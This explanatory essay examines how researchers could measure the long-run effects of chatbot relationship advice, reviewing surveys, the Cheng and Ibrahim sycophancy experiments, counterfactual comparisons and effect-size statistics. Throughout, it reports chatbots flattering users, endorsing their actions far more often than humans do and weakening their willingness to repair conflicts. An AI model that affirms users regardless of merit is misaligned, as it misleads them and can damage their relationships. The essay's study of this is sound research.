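# Measuring the long-run effects of AI advice on users' relationships

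## What is claimed about chatbot advice, and what a test must compare

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether to forgive a friend, how to reply to a cold message from a sister, or whether to stay with a partner. Some researchers say that the answers damage users' relationships. Much of their worry concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. Other researchers have met users who say the advice calmed them down and made them listen. Most experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks, but the feared harm and hoped-for benefit would build up over months and years. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare people who take chatbot advice with people who do something else, and the result depends in good part on what the second group does.

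### How common it is

In US surveys, roughly one in ten people have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 12% had done so. Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found a share of one in ten. The share differed widely by age in the adult survey, at 20% for those under 30, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, and 2% for those over 65, according to Pew's chart *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

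Pew did not ask specifically about relationships. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a closer figure. It reports that 27% of American adults online had used a chatbot for at least one social or emotional purpose in the past six months, a broad category that includes entertainment. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, or about 10% of adults online. These figures vary with the wording of the question. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support", 1.5 times the share in Pew's survey.

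Company records count conversations or messages, and the shares are smaller. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 4,500 of those conversations (12%) were about relationships, which is 0.7% of the filtered sample. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 48 million. Neither the surveys nor the company figures show how often the same person comes back for more advice. Someone who asked once in six months counts as much in the Elon figure as someone who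 asks every night, and an effect that builds up over a year presumably depends on how often a person asks.

### Four claims in one

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse (summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). But the title question of KQED's podcast episode *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* (2026) combines at least four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false: that the advice is bad, that it changes what users do, that it makes other people seem less satisfying, and that it displaces contact with them.

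Researchers can study whether the advice is bad from the text alone, without following users. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over its guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account. The classifier was also a version of Claude, and Anthropic warns that it may have misclassified some conversations. These rates don't measure how often the advice was bad, because blunt advice can be wrong and a user who blames a partner is sometimes right.

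Users seem to follow chatbots' advice, at least by their own account, so bad advice could harm them through what they do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites one in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons, so they do not follow advice indiscriminately. Neither result is evidence of whether the people who acted on the advice were better off.

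The claim about satisfaction doesn't depend on the advice being bad. A chatbot that is always available and always sounds understanding could raise the standard by which a user judges a tired partner. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* warns that instant affirmation can train people to expect constant reassurance, which intimate relationships rarely sustain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. People who discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeable chatbot for three weeks ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral one. The study detected no difference in the time the two groups spent with others, which is a good reason to treat dissatisfaction and displacement separately.

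Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, make the fullest argument for displacement. They think people come across emotional support while using a chatbot for something else, such as drafting a tense email, find it better than they expected, and go to the chatbot first the next time. Their main evidence is a 28-day study of 981 people. Among those who had a five-minute personal conversation with ChatGPT every day, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these are stated preferences, and the study did not count calls or visits. Myra Cheng, a Stanford researcher who studies sycophancy, similarly advises in a Stanford University report (2026) that people should not, for now, use AI "as a substitute for people" in such matters. But how much a user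 loses depends on whom the chatbot replaces, and spending an hour less with a friend who encourages a grudge may be no loss.

### The hopeful case

AI advice could also have the opposite of each of these effects. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle other people. The interviewees liked it best for difficult situations in close relationships. They said it eased their anger, kept quarrels from escalating and made them think about their own part. Several went to a chatbot because they did not trust their friends to be fair. One woman said that female friends will "almost always take your side" and conclude that the man is no good. Some interviewees also learned skills they could use without AI, and Wan and Hwang suggest that successful advice may gradually reduce the need for more of it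 rather than create dependence. McMaster University describes similar uses, such as softening the tone of a message after a conflict or practising how to make up before trying it in person.

Advice might also help someone leave a harmful relationship. A person whose partner controls the money and drives away friends may have nobody safe to ask. Anthropic found that some users said they came to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, though this finding covers high-stakes questions in general, not abuse in particular. *Chat, Should I Leave Him?* (Tseng and Liang, 2026), a study of 25 people who use AI for relationship advice, suggests that such tools might foster healthier relationships but might also worsen loneliness and abuse. A study that counted every break-up as a harm would wrongly record an escape from a violent partner as a failure of the advice.

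The hopeful evidence has the same weakness as much of the worrying evidence. Wan and Hwang's interviewees had all chosen to use AI in this way, and nobody knows how their quarrels would have gone without it. Larger surveys do not fix this. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's group of social and emotional users, 53% turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with people and about four in ten find it helpful with romantic problems, while 35% say it sometimes agrees with them too much and 6% say it sometimes discourages them from talking to others. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), a survey of 504 American adults, 47% reported no change, 16% a change for the worse and 10% a change for the better. Respondents can report how connected they feel, but they are poorly placed to judge how connected they would have felt without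 chatbots.

### Compared with what?

In an invented case, Hannah has lived with Joel for four years, and they quarrel about money and his mother. In January she starts describing the quarrels to a chatbot about once a week and asking it what to do. She rates her satisfaction with the relationship at 5.5 on a seven-point scale in January and 5.0 in December.

The chatbot's effect is the difference between Hannah's December rating of 5.0 and the rating she would have given that month if she had done something else about the same quarrels. It is not the half-point drop. Researchers call the rating under that alternative the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, and it depends on what she would have done instead. The numbers below are made up to show how much this matters.

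| What Hannah would have done instead | Her rating in December | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Taken no advice | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| Searched the web | 5.0 | 0 |
| Asked a friend | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Asked a less agreeable chatbot | 5.3 | −0.3 |

Depending on the row, the chatbot helped Hannah, made no difference, or harmed her. No single row is the correct one, because the rows are answers to different questions.

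Comparing a chatbot with no advice shows whether it helps more than brooding alone, which is the relevant question for people who have nobody to ask. The chatbot is also most likely to do well in this comparison, since Hannah might benefit just from writing the quarrel down. Comparing it with a web search shows what the conversation adds, because a search would give her general information but no reply to her own story.

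People who warn about displacement usually think of a friend's advice as the alternative to a chatbot's. But Wan and Hwang's interviewees complained that friends are not neutral. Liesel Sharabi, who directs a laboratory on relationships and technology at Arizona State University, says in ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026) that nobody should base every decision about a relationship on what one friend, or an AI, said. Still, a friend may know the other person involved and remember the last quarrel, and talking keeps the friendship going even if the advice is poor. A study that compares chatbots with friends therefore measures the effect of a friend's company as well as the effect of the advice.

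The comparison with a less agreeable chatbot isolates the effect of sycophancy. Developers can act on this comparison most directly. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor in relationship guidance. But the comparison cannot show whether Hannah should use a chatbot at all. If both versions kept her away from her friends to the same extent, it would show no effect on her friendships, even though both versions had harmed them.

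In practice, users without a chatbot would do a mixture of things. Hannah might have phoned her sister about some quarrels and let others pass, while another user has no sister to phone. Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, and it concedes that transcripts cannot show the answer to "who would they have asked instead". For anyone deciding whether to restrict this use of chatbots, the relevant comparison is with whatever mixture users would fall back on.

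### Standing in for the missing year

Nobody can observe how Hannah's December would have gone otherwise, so researchers have to compare her with other people. A control group is a set of participants who do not get the treatment under study, and their outcomes show what would have happened without it. Ibrahim and colleagues had one group that used no AI and another that used a neutral chatbot. Comparing users of the agreeable chatbot with the no-AI group measures the effect of using the chatbot at all, while comparing them with the neutral group isolates the effect of its affirmation.

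A control group is useful only to the extent that it resembles the treated group. A randomised trial makes the groups similar by assigning people to them by chance. With enough participants, troubled couples are split about evenly between the groups, as are other factors that nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment.

Without random assignment, confounders can distort the results. Suppose Joel loses his job. The couple quarrel more, Hannah's rating falls, and she worries and consults the chatbot more often. The job loss is a confounder because it affects both her chatbot use and her rating, making them move together even if neither causes the other. (The quarrels may also be what sends her to the chatbot, in which case the causation runs in reverse.) A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning them to anything,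 can follow thousands of people for years as they use whatever chatbots they like. It can show what changed first and compare Hannah's months of heavy use with her months of light use, but it cannot by itself rule out confounders such as the job loss.

To express the size of a difference, psychologists often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

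d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 out of 7 with the agreeable chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. They report this 0.19-point gap as d = 0.20, which implies a standard deviation a little under one point. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group scored above the agreeable group's average, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

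Preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, which researchers make before they see the data. It guards against selective reporting. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes should expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, and readers who see only that one will take it for a discovery. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their trial and listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main tests, so that result deserves less weight than the result of a main test.

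### The precedent of screen time

Researchers have disputed for years whether phones and social media make teenagers unhappy, often reaching opposite conclusions from the same large surveys. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, and others replied that such averages hide real harm. Research on chatbot advice faces much the same difficulties: the effects are small, analysts have many choices to make, unhappy people may be more likely to turn to the technology, and the comparison groups are often weak. But screen time is mostly a count of hours, while advice has content that people can follow or ignore. If two women each consult a chatbot fifty times in a year, it might tell one to apologise and the other to leave, and an average over both could hide a benefit and a harm.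 With their permission, however, a researcher can read what the chatbot told each of them, ask whether she did it, and ask her partner how it went.

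## One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what chatbots tell people about their quarrels and how one conversation changes the way people see those quarrels. They first measured how often 11 language models side with the user, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They did not follow the participants after the session, so any claim about effects over months or years goes beyond the data.

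### How often models side with the user

The team put 3,027 requests for personal advice to the models. Each request already had a human answer, either a popular Reddit comment or a reply from an advice columnist. A language model sorted all the answers, and the team checked its labels against those of human raters. They then calculated an endorsement rate, which counts only answers that take an explicit position on what the user did or plans to do:

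endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The human answers scored 39% and the models averaged about 87%. The abstract gives the difference as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and the main text gives 48%, but both figures are percentage points. The models' rate was more than twice the human rate. These rates count only answers that took a clear side, and for the typical model only 885 of the 3,027 requests got such an answer. The models therefore sided with the user in about 87% of the answers that took a side, not in 87% of all answers.

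For a harder test, the team used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which the verdict went against the poster, so the human baseline for siding with the poster was 0%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted commenter said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

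A model that gave verdicts at random would score about 50% on such a set, so the 51% shows that models often disagree with the crowd, but not that they are biased towards the user. To show bias, researchers would also need posts in which the crowd sided with the poster. The advice requests are better evidence of bias, because the human answers to them could either support or oppose the user.

Sycophancy is easier to measure without a human baseline when a question has a correct answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a mistaken belief from the user, and looked at the errors that appeared only when the user had stated the belief. Since a quarrel has no correct answer to check against, the nearest equivalent would be to tell a model the same story from each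 side and see whether it assures both people that they were right.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the choice of baseline in a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which raised questions of method and interpretation. The main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that popular comments and expert replies may not capture how people respond to each other in real life, where humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically". In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect that kind of neutrality from AI, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They say it is an open question whether close friends would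 differ more or less from the models.

The objection matters most for someone like Hannah, whose alternative to the chatbot is a friend rather than a Reddit forum. If her friends took her side 80% of the time, a chatbot that did so 87% of the time would add little. Nobody has measured how often friends do this, though Wan and Hwang's interviewees thought the rate was high.

The 11 models are also more than a year old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies with standard opening messages and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The messages were about decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away, so the result may not apply to quarrels.

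### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit. In one conflict, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a single reply, chosen at random, that either approved of "their" behaviour or condemned it.

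The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their past, such as one that began when they left someone out of an event, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

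After the reply or chat, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. To measure whether they felt in the right, the team asked, "is your behavior in this situation in the right or in the wrong?" To measure willingness to repair the conflict, the team averaged their agreement with three statements: that they should apologise, should "do something after this incident to make it better", and should change parts of their character to prevent a repeat.

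The table gives the average for the agreeable reply minus the average for the disapproving one, with this difference as a percentage of the disapproving group's average in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
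| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 25% in the last row would become about a third.

The effects were much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. This could be because people already have views about their own conflicts, though the experiments also differed in other ways. In the live chat, Cohen's d, estimated from the paper's confidence intervals, was about 0.6 for feeling in the right and about 0.26 for willingness to make amends. A d of 0.26 means that about 60% of the people who talked to the disapproving chatbot were more willing to make amends than the average person who talked to the agreeable one.

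Neither a warm tone nor the stated source of the reply detectably changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when told that it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a banner above an agreeable chatbot in an experiment with 2,610 people. One version said that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong. The explicit warnings lowered trust, but the team detected no change in how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A small protective effect is still possible. The confidence intervals for the explicit warnings' effect on how right people felt reach a d of about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

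Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so they can attribute the differences to them. They showed that a chatbot's approval or disapproval changes how people judge their own part in a conflict, at least right after they read its reply.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

The design does not show how much of the difference comes from the agreeable chatbot. Participants gave their ratings only after the chat, and no group went without one. All of the gap could in principle come from the disapproving chatbot, which talked people into feeling guilty. The team did consider a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. (In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral chatbot by having a second model strip the validating language from ordinary replies.)

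In the live chat, willingness to repair averaged about 4.7 with the disapproving chatbot and 4.2 with the agreeable one. If people who had no chat would have averaged 4.5, the agreeable chatbot made people less willing to repair. If they would have averaged 4.0, it made people more willing, though less so than the chatbot that told them they were wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann make the same criticism, and their own experiment included a comparison with no chat. Their 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how much to give to a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned them, for each decision, to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer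 together than without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

These were real choices, which is an advantage over ratings, but none involved a participant's own partner or friend. A person may take in counterarguments about an investment more easily than about their own behaviour. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

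### From one chat to a long-run claim

Myra Cheng told Stanford University that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but the experiments did not measure those skills. Sycophantic AI distorts "social judgments and behaviors", according to the abstract of *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of Science by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The evidence on behaviour is thin. Participants in the imagined conflicts wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. But the letters were never sent, and participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which they had just read in the reply.

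The three statements about repair measure what people think they should do, which is further from behaviour than the word "intention" suggests. Plenty of people think they should apologise but never do. Suppose 60 in 100 people meant to apologise after a disapproving chat and 50 in 100 after an agreeable one. If half of those who meant to apologise in each group did so, the difference would shrink from ten people in 100 to five, and a study would need about three times as many participants to detect it.

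To find out what people did, the team would have had to recruit participants whose conflicts were still going on, since a quarrel from years ago may leave nothing to repair. Two weeks later, they could have asked whether each participant had contacted the other person and apologised, and checked the answers against messages that participants agreed to share. Other trials have asked people whether they acted on a chatbot's advice. The debriefing would also have interfered with a follow-up. At the end of the live-chat session, the researchers told everyone that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion and that it was not a real judgement. This protected participants but probably weakened any lasting effect. Delaying the debriefing would have left people with a planted view of a real quarrel. Comparing two chatbots that people might use anyway would avoid most of this problem.

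The experiments also did not measure how long the effect lasts, and the consequences of repeated use depend heavily on that. Suppose someone has one agreeable chat a week, each chat lowers willingness to repair by 0.49 points, and the effects add up. If the effect halves every day, less than 0.01 points remain when the next chat begins. If it halves every four weeks, the loss remaining before each chat grows towards 2.6 points, a large change on a seven-point scale. Real effects would probably not add up so neatly. People might learn to discount the praise, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after a chat than less frequent users did. But participants in the live chat said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot, by 0.61 points out of 7. The team could have measured persistence by repeating the questions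 after a day, a week and a month. Measuring accumulation would have required assigning people to the same chatbot for many conversations and logging each one, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for three weeks.

Even a lasting change in the user might not harm the relationship. The disputes in the live chat were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody established who was at fault. If Hannah apologises for a quarrel that Joel started, she may restore the peace, or she may teach him that she will always give way. So a chatbot that makes her less willing to apologise could harm one relationship and help another. The other person in the conflict took no part in the study. A follow-up would have had to ask both people how close they felt, before the chat and again some months later, and whether they had since settled the quarrel and were still in touch.

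## Three weeks of agreeable advice

In May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues released a three-week trial that is the most direct test so far of how repeated agreeable advice affects relationships. It is the largest of their five preregistered studies, which together involved 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations with chatbots. According to the paper's title, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time". The evidence for greater effort comes from a single-conversation experiment that measured expected rather than actual effort. The evidence for lower satisfaction comes from the three-week trial, where satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

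### What people want from friends, and what the chatbot gives them

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would value four kinds of support with it, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) more from people, but the team detected no difference for practical information. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher on the same two kinds of support, emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but not detectably higher on information.

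In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally consult about their problem, discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the named person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

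Nobody in that study went on to have the conversation. Hannah might expect to have to explain a lot to her sister, then phone her and find that she understands at once, or she might not phone at all. Feeling that she has talked enough is also hard to classify as a harm, because the chatbot may have helped her settle the matter.

### The design of the trial

For the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The agreeable chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on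 the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, and answered questions after every session and every week. The fourth group only completed one survey at the start and another at the end.

Participants chose what to discuss from 16 topics, including relationships, careers and personal habits. *New study*, an account of the trial in the psychology newsletter Techno Sapiens, gives ending a friendship and using unhealthy coping strategies as examples. Agreeing with a user on subjects like these can do harm, since someone who is told she is right to drop a friend may lose that friend. A flattering reply to a request for gift ideas carries little risk. Choosing risky topics was sensible in a trial that had only three weeks to find an effect, but the results do not describe the average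 chatbot conversation.

The schedule was artificial too. Hannah goes to a chatbot when she and Joel have quarrelled, while these participants had to find something to say every other day and received a bonus for finishing. That could weaken the effect if people talked about problems they hardly cared about, or strengthen it if they confided more than they otherwise would have. The chatbots also kept no information from one conversation to the next, unlike commercial products with a memory feature.

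The neutral chatbot improves on the disapproving one that Cheng and colleagues used, because it lets the team separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. But the team made it by removing validating language from ordinary replies, which may have removed sympathy as well as agreement. If a man writes that his father is dying, "that sounds very hard" validates him without endorsing anything he has done. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from comfort. Agreement is also correct when the user is right, so the trial measures the effect of affirmation in general, not just undeserved affirmation.

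Dropout was modest. In the chatbot groups, 84.3% of participants completed all 12 sessions, and 90% of the no-AI group completed both surveys. The team found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, though the statistics they give fit a test of only the three chatbot groups. They compared people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied (the intention-to-treat principle). Participants did not know which version of the chatbot they had, so they could not easily adjust their answers to suit the hypothesis.

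### One main result and one exploratory result

Ibrahim and colleagues named four primary outcomes for the trial, meaning measures chosen in advance as its main tests. These were how inclined people were to seek advice from their chatbot compared with close friends and family, how understood they felt by other humans, their intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to accept that they may be wrong), and their self-enhancement (the habit of rating oneself above others). Secondary and exploratory outcomes carry less weight, even when the preregistration lists them.

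The table compares the agreeable group with the neutral group. A positive d means the agreeable group scored higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two chatbots had the same effect.

| Status | Outcome | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Preference for AI over close friends and family as a source of advice | 0.19 | 0.034 (adjusted) |
| Primary | Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
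| Primary | Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Primary | Self-enhancement, compared with the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Primary | Self-enhancement, compared with people they know | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Exploratory | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 (adjusted) |
| Secondary or exploratory | Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 (adjusted) |

Only the first of the four primary outcomes showed a clear effect. People in both groups still preferred friends and family for advice, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable chatbot. This is a stated preference, and it concerns the particular chatbot they had been using. The difference between the groups appeared early and then held steady, so the trial gives no sign that it would keep growing over a year. The feeling of being understood by the chatbot did grow in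 both groups, and it grew more steeply in the agreeable one.

The team detected no difference in feeling understood by other people, the primary outcome closest to satisfaction with social interactions. But judging by the p-value, d could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.07, so a loss as large as the one in satisfaction remains possible. The estimate for satisfaction is equally imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly −0.36 to −0.04.

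The adjusted p-values appear to correct for comparing the agreeable group with more than one other group, but not for the number of outcomes. The team also asked about mood, certainty, helpfulness, intentions to follow the advice and actions taken, among other things. A strict correction for just three outcomes would raise the p-value for satisfaction from 0.022 to 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. That correction may be too strict, because the team had named satisfaction as a measure before seeing the data and the direction of the result fits the shorter studies. Still, the finding is not settled until a trial with satisfaction as its primary outcome replicates it.

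The size of d also depends on the choice of standard deviation, so small differences between values of d mean little. Researchers can divide a difference by the spread of the raw scores or by the smaller spread left after accounting for each person's starting score. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, the second spread is about 71% of the first, so a difference of d = 0.20 by the first method becomes 0.28 by the second.

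### Why satisfaction was lower

One simple explanation is that the agreeable chatbot turned people against their friends. If it kept telling Hannah that Joel was in the wrong, she would enjoy his company less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person detectably more than people who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This makes it more likely that some of the large gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. Because the study covered only one conversation, it also cannot rule out resentment that builds up over twelve.

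The team's own explanation is that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. In the agreeable group this gap was only 0.13 points. To see whether the narrower gap explained the lower satisfaction, the team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator. In its basic form the calculation multiplies two numbers:

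indirect effect = (effect of the treatment on the mediator) × (link between the mediator and the outcome among people given the same treatment)

The agreeable chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, and the team report an indirect effect on satisfaction of −0.079 points. These figures imply that, among people with the same chatbot, each extra point of gap went with about 0.18 points more satisfaction. The indirect effect is 41% of the total difference in satisfaction between the two groups.

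The first number in the product is a causal effect because chatbots were assigned at random, but the second is a correlation because nobody assigned people to feel more or less understood. Suppose Hannah and her sister fall out in the second week. Hannah feels less understood by people, which narrows her gap, and she is less satisfied with her social life. Her data would count as evidence for the team's explanation even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it. Reverse causation is also possible, since someone who has grown tired of her friends may decide that they never really understood her. The mediator also overlaps with the outcome, because it includes a rating of how well other people understand the participant, which is part of what makes their company satisfying.

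The team found similar pathways for the shift towards AI advice. They attribute 59% of it to feeling understood by the chatbot, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These percentages add up to 141%, so they are not separate parts of a whole. Someone who feels understood will usually find the conversation helpful too, and the same part of the effect can then be counted under both.

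After Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for the gap, the remaining effect on satisfaction was no longer significant (p = 0.13). They take this to suggest that satisfaction fell because the chatbot came so close to the people in participants' lives. But 59% of the difference remained. The lack of significance reflects an imprecise estimate and doesn't show that the remaining effect is zero.

Measuring the supposed cause before the supposed effect solves part of the problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They measured participants' social lives after one week and their loneliness at the end. They estimated that more time with others accounted for roughly a quarter of the fall in loneliness. In a separate analysis, they estimated that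 greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for roughly half. Yet a participant who made a friend in the first week would have socialised more and felt less lonely later, with or without ChatGPT. To rule out such explanations, researchers have to vary the mediator themselves. In a trial like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, they could add a chatbot that shows it has understood the user and then disagrees.

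These weaknesses affect only the explanation. The difference in satisfaction between the two groups rests on random assignment and stands or falls separately.

### The case that the shift matters

A difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction is small, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it matters because it is not confined to a few vulnerable people. Most public concern about sycophancy has followed extreme cases, such as chatbots that reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts. In the trial, the effects on the primary outcomes were not detectably larger among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. The team conclude that sycophancy may have lasting effects on "the median user", and a slight shift in the median user, across many millions of people, could change where people in general look for support. The evidence for a widespread effect is stronger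 for the preference for AI advice than for satisfaction, which the subgroup comparisons did not include. Detecting a difference between subgroups also takes far more participants than detecting an average effect, so the trial could have missed a harm concentrated in one group.

The team has other reasons to think that the trial understates the problem. Its chatbots had no memory, and a product that remembers a user's history could seem even more understanding. The trial also assigned chatbots at random, whereas people appear to prefer the agreeable one when they can choose. In the fifth study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more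 likely than participants who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If users seek out agreement, offering them a choice of chatbot personalities will not protect them, and the team thinks that developers will have to change the models.

The advice may also do harm more slowly. The team compared the chatbots' recommendations and found that the agreeable one's were more focused on the user and less considerate of others. Its users also reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. If Hannah had spent three weeks being told to put herself first, the damage might show only months later, when Joel had had enough, and a survey at the end of the third week would miss it.

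The three-week study might equally miss a recovery. Participants gave their last ratings while the conversations were still fresh, and some may have been comparing their friends with a very attentive chatbot they had talked to that day. The contrast could fade within a week of stopping, or people could get used to the praise. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects intensify or level off over months or years. All the ratings of social life also came from the participants, who might have become harder to please or might only have changed how they used the seven-point scale. Their friends might have noticed the first change but would not have noticed the second.

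### Two chatbots cannot stand in for none

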